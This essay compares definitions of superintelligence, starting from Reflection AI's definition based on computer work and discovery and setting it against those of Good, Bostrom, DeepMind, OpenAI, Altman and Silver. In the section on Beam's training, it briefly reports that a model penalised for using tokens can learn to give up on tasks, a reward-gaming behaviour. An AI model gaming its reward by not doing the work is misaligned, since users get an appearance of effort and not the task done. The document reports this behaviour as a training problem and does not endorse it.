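# Superintelligence defined by computer work and discovery

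## The definition and where it comes from

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that surpasses humans in intellectual ability. Writers on AI disagree about which abilities count and how large the lead must be, and some define the word by what a system accomplishes instead of by a comparison with people. *A Path to Superintelligence*, a post that the American company Reflection AI published on 7 March 2025 as it introduced itself to the public, gives a definition of this kind. It describes superintelligence as "an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer", and adds that, besides helping to automate the work people already do, the system will "discover better ways of doing things that we hadn't considered". Its example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and especially AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised experts in March 2016.

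This definition has an automation clause, about doing most work, and a discovery clause, about finding better ways. How the two fit together is less clear than it first seems.

### The founders and AlphaGo

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in March 2024, after working as researchers at Google DeepMind. Laskin is chief executive and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer, according to Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026).

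Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012, when it was a London startup with about two dozen employees. He worked on AlphaGo as an engineer. According to Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile for the investor Sequoia Capital, project leader David Silver asked him to speed up the program's neural networks on graphics chips. Antonoglou then moved the system onto the first chips Google had designed for AI, which were unreliable. If he had failed to make them work, he says, "we wouldn't be able to achieve the things that we achieved with AlphaGo". He went on to work on AlphaGo's successors: AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go starting from random play; AlphaZero, which added chess and the Japanese game shogi; and MuZero, which learned without being given the rules.

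Laskin, who did not work on AlphaGo, had just finished a doctorate in quantum physics when he read the AlphaGo paper and changed careers. He recalls the program as "a real glimpse into what it will be like to live among superintelligence". The company's post similarly calls the 2016 match "the first time we internalized what superintelligence would feel like". A Go program became the model for a definition about computer work largely because of who wrote the definition. One of the founders had helped build AlphaGo, and it was the one vivid example they had of a machine outdoing people.

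In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Reflection*, Antonoglou says of move 37, "It could think of things that people hadn't thought of before". This is close to the discovery clause and suggests that the "we" in "we hadn't considered" means people in general, not one company's staff or customers.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and the word "general"

Reflection proposed to reach superintelligence by combining two lines of research. The first produced large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns by predicting the next fragment of text, or token, across an enormous body of writing. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and use tools. Reflection's own model of late 2026, Beam, has 501 billion parameters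 and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Reinforcement learning, the other line, is training by trial and error. The program attempts something and receives a score, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. As Antonoglou puts it in Kosner's profile, "Things that it gets right, it should just do more of". In Go the reward is winning, and AlphaZero collected its experience by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. A language model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software, and the reward has to be chosen more carefully. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection wanted Beam to be brief, so it penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a team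 that applies such a penalty naively gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up uses fewer tokens than doing the work. Reflection's remedy was to train the model on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

An autonomous system plans and completes a task without a person directing each step. Laskin complained that the language models he found at Google lacked this ability. "They can't do any work for you autonomously", he told Kosner, although "they'll answer almost any question that you have". He expected generality to come from language models and capability from reinforcement learning. Reflection's stated strategy was to use reinforcement learning to scale up what language models can do on their own.

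The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not appear in the post. It usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. AGI had been the field's usual name for its goal, and Antonoglou says he joined DeepMind because nobody else was seriously considering building it. By early 2025 the term was losing favour. The Decoder's *Investors bet big on new superintelligent AI startups*, a report on Reflection's launch, noted that OpenAI had begun to describe AGI as a gradual evolution and that Anthropic preferred the term "powerful AI".

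Reflection sorted existing AI systems differently. It described language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini as "generally intelligent systems", and AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero and the Deep Q Network (an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play video games) as "narrow superintelligent systems". Nobody had built a system with both properties, which the company called "general superintelligence". In this vocabulary, superintelligence is not a stage that comes after AGI, because a program can be superintelligent at one thing and unable to do anything else. The automation clause describes only the general kind.

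### The parts of the definition

The autonomy requirement rules out even a very good tool if it works only while a person steers it. If every office worker used an AI assistant all day and approved each of its steps, the assistant might contribute to most cognitive work without meeting the definition. The company blurred this requirement a little in its next sentence by writing that the system will "help automate" existing work, since helping leaves more room for people than doing most of the work.

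The definition does not specify whether "most" is a share of tasks, hours, wages or occupations. The choice affects the result, because a job may consist of many short routine tasks and a few long difficult ones. By any of these measures, a system that failed at a third of computer work could still qualify, even if that third were the hardest. The phrase "will do" describes what happens in the economy, not merely what a machine could do under test. Read strictly, it excludes a system able to do everything until people put it to use. The company probably did not intend this reading, since it was describing something to build, but the wording allows it.

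"Cognitive work" appears once in the post, with no explanation. Elsewhere the company used "computer work", "computer-driven tasks" and "computer-based work", apparently to mean the same thing.

The phrase "on a computer" can be read in two ways. It may describe the work, so that the definition covers what people now do at a keyboard and leaves out the thinking of a nurse at a bedside or a judge in a courtroom. Or it may describe how the system operates, in which case the definition covers most cognitive work of every kind. The post's plan ends with expansion to "all other categories of computer-based work", which favours the narrower reading. On either reading, the definition requires no robots or manual skill.

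Under the discovery clause, the new way of doing things must be better, which supposes some standard for judging it, and people must not have considered it before. The comparison with AlphaGo suggests that people must also learn from the discovery, because the company credited the program with "new strategies in the game of Go that expanded human knowledge".

The automation clause does not mention being better than people. A system could satisfy it by doing most computer work as well as an ordinary competent employee. Speed and low cost might make such a system formidable, but the clause requires neither. The only comparative in the two sentences is the "better" in the discovery clause, so how much the definition requires depends heavily on whether discovery is part of it.

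### The minimal reading and the full reading

On the minimal reading, superintelligence is an autonomous system that does most cognitive work on a computer, and the discovery clause is a prediction about any such system, not part of the definition. On the full reading, the system must also find better methods that people had not considered.

If the prediction is true, the readings pick out the same systems, so the choice between them hardly matters. They give different results only if some system can do most computer work without discovering anything. Suppose a system kept accounts, wrote software and answered letters, always by methods its makers already knew. It would be a superintelligence on the minimal reading, and Reflection's forecast about it would be false, but on the full reading it would not be a superintelligence, though still very capable.

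A system could do most computer work and still leave all discovery to people, because discovery may be only a small share of that work. This is possible even though research is itself cognitive work and much of it happens on computers.

On balance, the wording of the passage supports the full reading. "We think of it as" introduces only the first sentence, which favours the minimal reading. But the second sentence has the form "not only ... but also", and its first half repeats the automation clause in softer words. If that half restates a condition, the other half is naturally read as a condition too. The company's use of "superintelligent" for AlphaGo also supports the full reading. AlphaGo didn't automate office work, so the company must have chosen the word for another reason, and the post emphasises AlphaGo's new strategies. This evidence is not decisive, because the company also applied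 the word to the Deep Q Network without crediting it with any discovery, so superhuman skill at a game may have been enough.

The rest of the post fits the minimal reading better. It doesn't mention discovery again after the sentence about move 37. The company planned to build a superintelligent coding system first and then extend the method to other computer work. It proposed to measure progress by "tangible value in real-world scenarios" and offered no test for whether a system had found something new. The full reading therefore seems to better describe what the founders admired, but the programme they set out requires only the minimal reading.

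### What became of the definition

In July 2025 Reflection narrowed the idea with its first product, Asimov, an agent (a program that acts on its user's behalf). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Asimov took in a business's emails, chat messages, project notes and code to work out why the business's software was built as it was. The programme notes to The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025) summarise Laskin's view at the time that superintelligence becomes a tractable engineering problem "once you scope it to the enterprise level". The standard was an AI that understands a company's systems as deeply as its principal engineer does.

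A larger change followed on 9 October 2025, when Reflection announced $2 billion in new funding at a reported valuation of $8 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure*, 2025) and said it would now build open-weight models. A model's weights are the parameters it has after training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Reflection argued in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that a handful of closed laboratories would otherwise control the technology on which everything else runs. In the announcement, Reflection calls its goal "frontier open intelligence" and does not use the word "superintelligence".

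Reflection's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a January advertisement for an open-source lead, describes the company's mission as "to build open superintelligence and make it accessible to all". A later advertisement with the same title, for an engineer to build applications, exists in two versions. One has the January wording, while the other, dated 14 March 2026, gives the mission as to "make intelligence open and accessible to all". Someone at the company seems to have taken "superintelligence" out of the sentence. But Reflection's undated *Research* page still calls building superintelligence "the defining project of our time".

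The October announcement, the research page and the advertisements neither repeat the March 2025 definition of superintelligence nor offer a different one. Where they still use the word, they do not explain it, and they emphasize who will have access to the technology.

Reflection unveiled Beam, its first open-weight model, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. The company presents it as a workhorse for coding and agent work. Marshall noted that Beam trails the best Chinese models on a widely used test of command-line tasks, according to Reflection's own published scores. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows the company moving beyond code. The training areas it lists include software engineering, mathematics, web search and "professional knowledge work", which is the kind of work the automation clause covers.

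## Definitions that compare a machine with human ability

Reflection's automation clause sets an amount of work without comparing the machine with any group of people. The best-known definitions of superintelligence instead require the machine to be cleverer than some group of people. A machine that nobody ever used could satisfy most of these definitions. They differ in which humans they use for comparison, at which tasks and by what margin, and hardly any of them mention autonomy.

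### Surpassing the cleverest person

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates this more formally, requiring that the machine's intelligence far surpass that of every human in every intellectual domain. The machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, a combination of talents that no single person has, but it does not have to beat a team.

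Because Good's definition covers "all" intellectual activities, it includes designing machines. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument requires technical creativity, so it is part of the definition even though he did not list it.

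The argument has a gap, because teams design computers, and a machine that surpassed each engineer individually might still fall short of the whole team. Good does not seem to have thought the difference was very large. In 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains were easier to make in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

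In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) kept the comparison with individuals but relaxed the word "all". He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he named scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability among those fields. Scientific creativity is the counterpart of Reflection's discovery clause, which came 27 years later. An intellect much more creative than the best scientists would presumably find things they had not considered, so Bostrom did not need a separate condition for discovery.

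Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

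No machine could meet a literal requirement to be far better than humans at every task, because some tasks have a ceiling. A careful child can play perfect tic-tac-toe, and no machine can do better. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, addressed this by grading performance within a domain. A machine is weakly superhuman if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, strongly superhuman if it beats everyone by a significant margin, and optimal if nothing could do better. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain, which seems to be what Good and Bostrom intended.

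### Speed, numbers and quality

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes a shorter definition from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters to people. This definition does not specify which humans, but a later chapter of Bostrom's book makes the comparison with the best current human minds. That chapter also distinguishes different ways in which an intellect could "greatly" exceed humans.

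Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as one that matches everything a human intellect can do "but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His example is a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A system could meet this definition even if a person with enough time could have had all the same ideas.

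A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together perform far better than "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet with Earth's present technology and a million times its population. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist as great as Newton, about 700,000 such scientists would be alive there at once. In 1998 Bostrom had ruled out companies and research communities as the wrong kind of thing. In 2014 he still excluded present-day ones, but because they did not perform well enough.

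A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom conceded that this idea is unclear, because nobody has met a mind above the human range. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses the difference between people and other animals to explain that such a system could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom thought any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could accomplish the same things.

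It is less certain than the imaginary planet suggests that having more workers can make up for lower quality. *Superintelligence 5* points out that someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. One reader in the discussion below the guide objected that the modern world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna but has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Another replied that, in science, earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. The participants did not settle the question, and the same uncertainty affects how to rate a system made up of a great many merely competent workers.

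### Beating every person at once

*Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced adjectives such as "greatly" with percentiles. It sorts AI systems by how well they perform and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels. An Emerging system is about equal to an unskilled human. A Competent one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert one at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th. A Superhuman system, at the top level, outperforms 100% of humans, and is called artificial superintelligence (ASI) if its abilities are general.

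In the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The list does not name scientific creativity, which is included only if one counts research among the tasks. The top level also sets no margin, so a system that beat the world's best performer at each task only slightly would qualify. This is a weaker requirement than Good's "far surpass". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system might qualify even if a person directed every step.

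The table lists AlphaZero as a superhuman narrow system but, a little surprisingly, puts AlphaGo one level down, as a Virtuoso. Reflection put the two programs in the same category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the table treats generality as yes or no. They proposed five levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate across the "majority" of human cognitive domains, a threshold close to Reflection's "most".

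The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) uses a similar comparison for a political purpose. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025 with hundreds of signatures, as one signatory reported in Asia Times. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but the accompanying context describes the stated goal of many leading AI companies as superintelligence that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

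"All humans" probably means each human, as in Good's definition, but it could mean everyone working together, which would be a far higher bar. "Significantly" restores the margin over human performance that *Levels of AGI* leaves out. The word "can" makes this a definition of ability, and it again doesn't mention autonomy. "Essentially all cognitive tasks" includes creative research. The description of the companies is fair to at least some of them. Two weeks later, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defined superintelligence in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as the point when an AI can go far beyond human performance at all tasks.

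### Outperforming a whole research field

Google DeepMind researchers have since set a much higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, revised that November) examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with the Competent level of *Levels of AGI*. It defines ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, where "superhuman" means better than large groups of experts, not just individual experts.

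They chose groups partly to avoid having to decide whether an AI system is one individual or many. This is hard to decide because one system may run as millions of copies in parallel, but it matters little when the standard is itself a group. The standard is also an ideal, so outperforming a poorly coordinated group isn't enough. It is the best that a large, well-coordinated team drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its single best member or a team of the best size. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise.

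Genewein and colleagues illustrate the standard by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, about ten times faster or better. If the group had 30,000 members, the machine would have to improve on 300,000 years of expert labour in about one year.

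The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because a standard of "what experts can do" would otherwise rise over time, as better tools, better education and AI itself make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no machine could ever surpass them. Genewein and colleagues judge that their imaginary group would not have the means to build an ASI while working on its answer. The year also falls before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks, so the experts have none of the tools that came out of that boom. In 2014, Bostrom had similarly tied his collective form of superintelligence to the performance levels of the early twenty-first century. He remarked that modern humanity might itself be approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

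This definition compares a machine with experts as they were in 2010. Experts with the AI tools of 2026 can do things that the 2010 group could not, and the difference will grow. A machine could therefore eventually count as an ASI on this definition while being no better than the people of its time who use other machines.

The report considers an alternative that avoids dates. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. The people use the same AI they are compared with, so the standard cannot keep moving out of the machine's reach. Good had anticipated the stage before a system meets this standard. He guessed that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working in very close partnership would achieve the best intellectual feats.

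Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than their own, perhaps much higher, because people working with a powerful AI might still add something when the AI is far into the range they want to call superintelligent. It could also mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if humans could contribute no cognitive work in theory, somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things that humans find worthwhile. The first reason is a matter of convenience for a report about the transition, and the second is an objection to the name more than to the test. Someone who wanted to know when human researchers stop mattering to research might reasonably prefer the rejected definition.

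Nobody can run either test in full. No one is going to assemble tens of thousands of experts and take away every tool made since 2010. For a few old problems, the record of past human attempts is a rough substitute. Mathematicians had worked for decades on whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, and the report lists an AI-built proof for the case with an outside force among the achievements of 2026. Even fifty such results would not establish how the same system compares with humans across virtually all domains.

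That breadth requirement is also why the report rules out AlphaGo by name, together with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Each is superhuman in a single domain. Genewein and colleagues use ASI as short for artificial *general* superintelligence, so a "narrow" superintelligence, as Reflection considered AlphaGo to be, would be a contradiction. Nobody disputes what AlphaGo could do, so in that respect the disagreement is only about a word, but it affects whether move 37 counts as an example of superintelligent behaviour. It does if AlphaGo was a superintelligence, whereas on DeepMind's usage it was a superhuman move by a system that lacked the breadth superintelligence requires.

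DeepMind's definition does not make autonomy a separate condition either. But autonomy would be hard to avoid in practice, because people who had to approve each step could hardly keep up with a machine that does a decade of a research field's work in a year.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Two of the report's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007, and the report leans on it to justify definitions as loose as "significantly more capable". The measure is a weighted sum of how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

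$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It includes both a world and a task to do in it.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- *V*, with *μ* and *π* attached, is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, a number from 0 to 1.
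- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2 to the power of −*K*(*μ*) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results for all environments, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

We can compare an agent that can only play a board game with one that is fairly good at everything by imagining that only three environments exist, with the made-up complexities below.

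| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button that lights up | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Continue a repeating pattern | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Win a board game | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.4 |

The specialist scores 1 × 1/32, or about 0.03. The generalist scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/32, or about 0.29, out of a possible 0.41. The specialist plays the game perfectly but still ranks far below the generalist, much as AlphaGo does on DeepMind's definition.

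The weights also limit how much a discovery can raise the score. Learning to play the board game perfectly would raise the generalist's score by about 0.019, while improving from 0.8 to 0.9 at pressing buttons would raise it by 0.025. High ability in one complicated environment therefore adds very little, and the environments of actual science are far more complicated than five bits. A system could make a discovery that transformed a field and barely raise its score.

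The measure places intelligence on a continuum that includes median human intelligence and anything above it. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses more credence, updates on what it observes and chooses actions to maximise expected reward. Genewein and colleagues argue that with a continuum, one does not need to know exactly where AGI or ASI begins, so long as their scores differ significantly.

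Nobody can calculate the score, however, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. AIXI is also incomputable, although researchers have written algorithms that approximate it. The formula also doesn't specify the score above which an agent is superintelligent. That threshold would have to be set separately, for example by measuring people, and no one knows what a person would score.

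The ranking can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In the toy example, suppose the language has a built-in command for the board game, so that the game needs 2 bits and the buttons need 5. The specialist then scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.20, reversing their order. Changing the language alters any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, so theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice.

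Another objection concerns the range of tasks, since people are good at only a small and peculiar selection of all possible problems. According to *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), averaging over every possible problem can lead to the "somewhat controversial" result that modern AI is already smarter than any human, though perhaps not smarter than humanity as a whole. Most people would take that as a reason to distrust the average. The DeepMind report mentions the obvious remedy of counting only tasks of present or future human interest. If this restriction were applied strictly, AIXI would lose many of its proven guarantees, and somebody would have to decide which tasks count. The report's working definition of ASI makes the same restriction in words.

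### Where the automation clause falls

| Definition | Which humans? | Which tasks? | By what margin? | Autonomy required? | Scientific creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | No | Implied |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | No | Named |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans; elsewhere, the best current minds | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | No | Implied |
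| *Levels of AGI*, top level | Every individual | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead | No | Only if research counts as a task |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | No | Implied |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, about ten times faster | Not stated | Implied |
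| Reflection, automation clause | None named | Most cognitive work on a computer | None | Yes | No |

The automation clause doesn't specify a level of performance, so placing it on this scale requires assuming one. At minimum, the clause requires ordinary competence in each job, which is close to the Competent level of *Levels of AGI*, the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. This standard is somewhat above DeepMind's AGI if "median human" is taken literally, because the median human cannot audit a company or write a database. Either way, under this minimal reading, Reflection's superintelligence is roughly equivalent to DeepMind's AGI.

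A system that works like a good expert in each job could be classified higher. Genewein and colleagues allow that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be "a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. It would still not be a superintelligence under Good's or Bostrom's definition.

The clause is undemanding because it drops the comparison with people, not because it is restricted to computers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a system that has all the interfaces of a human working virtually, such as text, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. His system also works at a computer, but the bar is very high because it must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

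Software is easy to copy and speed up, so one could argue that competence is enough for superintelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing because any AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms. The argument is fairly strong for speed. A system that could do everything an ordinary professional does, not just most of it, and do it a thousand times faster would meet Bostrom's first form. The argument is weaker for copying. Most computer work consists of separate jobs that copies can do side by side, and doing all of them would be an enormous economic achievement. But DeepMind's test sets a single hard problem, and a hundred thousand copies of an average programmer might never solve one that tens of thousands of experts had failed to solve.

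The clause requires more autonomy than the other definitions in the table. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises performance-based definitions of AGI because they do not address autonomy, and because whoever makes the claim can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks afterwards. The first criticism also applies to the definitions from Good, Bostrom and the Statement. A machine that surpassed every scientist, but only when prompted at each step, would meet their definitions but not Reflection's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ASI as able to "potentially set its own goals", but that is a different and larger power than finishing an assigned task unaided. The second criticism applies to Reflection's definition too, because Reflection never specified what counts as cognitive work.

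The automation clause requires less ability than the comparative definitions but more independence, so a system can meet either kind of definition without meeting the other. This could matter if someone tried to turn the *Statement on Superintelligence* into law. A ban that used the statement's wording would not cover an autonomous system that did most of the world's computer work at the level of a competent employee, even though the company that built it could call it a superintelligence under the company's own minimal definition.

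## Definitions that name an achievement, and the dispute over the word

The automation clause in Reflection's definition of superintelligence closely resembles OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence from seven years earlier. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions require autonomy and set the amount of work at "most".

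OpenAI's definition is mostly harder to satisfy than Reflection's. Under OpenAI's charter, a system has to do the work better than people, although the charter doesn't specify which people. Under Reflection's automation clause, it only has to do the work adequately. Economically valuable work also includes nursing, building and cooking, which no program can do without a body. Suppose computer work earned 60% of all wages. A program without robots would then have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of computer work to count as OpenAI's AGI. On the minimal reading, doing a little over half of it would be enough to count as Reflection's superintelligence. Reflection's definition is stricter only in that "will do" implies that somebody puts the system to use.

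The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented the charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people. The definition does not quite require that, because a system could outperform people at much paid work by being fast, cheap and always available.

OpenAI reportedly had a second test for AGI, based on profit. TIME reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest backer, would lose access to the company's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. Their unpublished agreement defined AGI as a system that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, which was $100 billion at the time. OpenAI's board kept "reasonable discretion" over declaring that AGI had been achieved. The profit test sets no requirements about tasks or people, so in principle a system could pass it by doing one lucrative thing very well.

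### Altman's criteria and Silver's

By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling AGI "a very sloppy term". In a blog post that month he wrote that the company was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define superintelligence there, but he has since described it in several ways.

In the January 2025 post, Altman wrote that "superintelligent tools could massively accelerate scientific discovery and innovation", far beyond what people can manage alone. TIME took this to be a key difference, for him, between superintelligence and AGI. The word "tools" suggests that people use them, so a criterion based on the pace of science does not obviously require autonomy. Meeting it also depends on much besides the machine. A new drug has to go through clinical trials however quickly an AI designs it, and a brilliant system in a world with few laboratories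 might hardly change the rate of progress.

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence". "Cannot" is much stronger than Reflection's "hadn't considered". An AI that found an idea people could have had but overlooked would satisfy Reflection's discovery clause but not Altman's criterion. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which Fortune first ran in September 2025, also quotes Altman as saying he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy before long. He did not connect that forecast with superintelligence, a term he used only for discovery.

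At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman said that a superintelligence would be capable of doing "a better job being the CEO of a major ...", himself included (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). This compares superintelligence with the best person in one occupation, so it partly belongs with the definitions from Good and Bostrom, but it is more a prediction than a definition. Altman said that superintelligence would reach this level "at some point on its development curve", so an early version might not be better than human executives. He thought early versions might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

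These remarks come from a blog post, an interview and a speech, and Altman may not have intended any of them as a definition. The achievements they describe also aren't in order of difficulty. A system might run a company very well without discovering anything, or make discoveries beyond human reach but manage people badly.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026), set a more demanding standard. In an April interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said that what he calls a superintelligence would "discover new forms of science or technology or government or economics for itself". He does not expect language models to do this, because they learn from what humans already know.

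A new result in physics would not obviously satisfy Silver, because he asks for new *forms* of science. The phrase "for itself" requires autonomy in making discoveries, whereas OpenAI and Reflection wanted autonomy in getting work done. Including government and economics also makes the criterion much harder to check. A program can test within hours whether a new strategy wins at Go, but nobody could be confident that a new form of government was better than the old ones until a society had lived under it, probably for years.

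WIRED introduces Silver as the man who gave the world its first glimpse of superintelligence, but AlphaGo would fail his test because it only found new ways to play a game that people had invented. Antonoglou's company counts AlphaGo as a narrow superintelligence. Silver and Antonoglou, who built AlphaGo together, therefore now lead companies that use the word to mean quite different things.

| Criterion | Date | Term | Rests on |
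|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | April 2018 | AGI | Work |
| Reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft | Reported January 2025 | AGI | Effects (profit) |
| Altman: much faster scientific progress | January 2025 | Superintelligence | Effects (pace of science) |
| Reflection: automation clause | March 2025 | Superintelligence | Work |
| Reflection: discovery clause | March 2025 | Superintelligence | Discovery |
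| Altman: discoveries humans cannot make on their own | September 2025 | Superintelligence | Discovery |
| Altman: a better chief executive than any executive | February 2026 | Superintelligence | Work |
| Silver: new forms of science, technology, government or economics | April 2026 | Superintelligence | Discovery |

Reflection's definition is the only one in the table that combines work and discovery. The combination is awkward because work accumulates job by job, while a discovery is a single event. "Most" therefore makes sense as a threshold for work, even though nobody has agreed how to measure it. For discoveries, neither Reflection nor Altman specified how many a system must make or how important they must be.

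### Whether to protect the word or replace it

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, made a fuller case against "AGI" in a 2026 essay. She describes the concept as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. Definitions differ in whether they require AI to match people or exceed them, cover all tasks or only cognitive ones, and focus on economic value or efficient learning.

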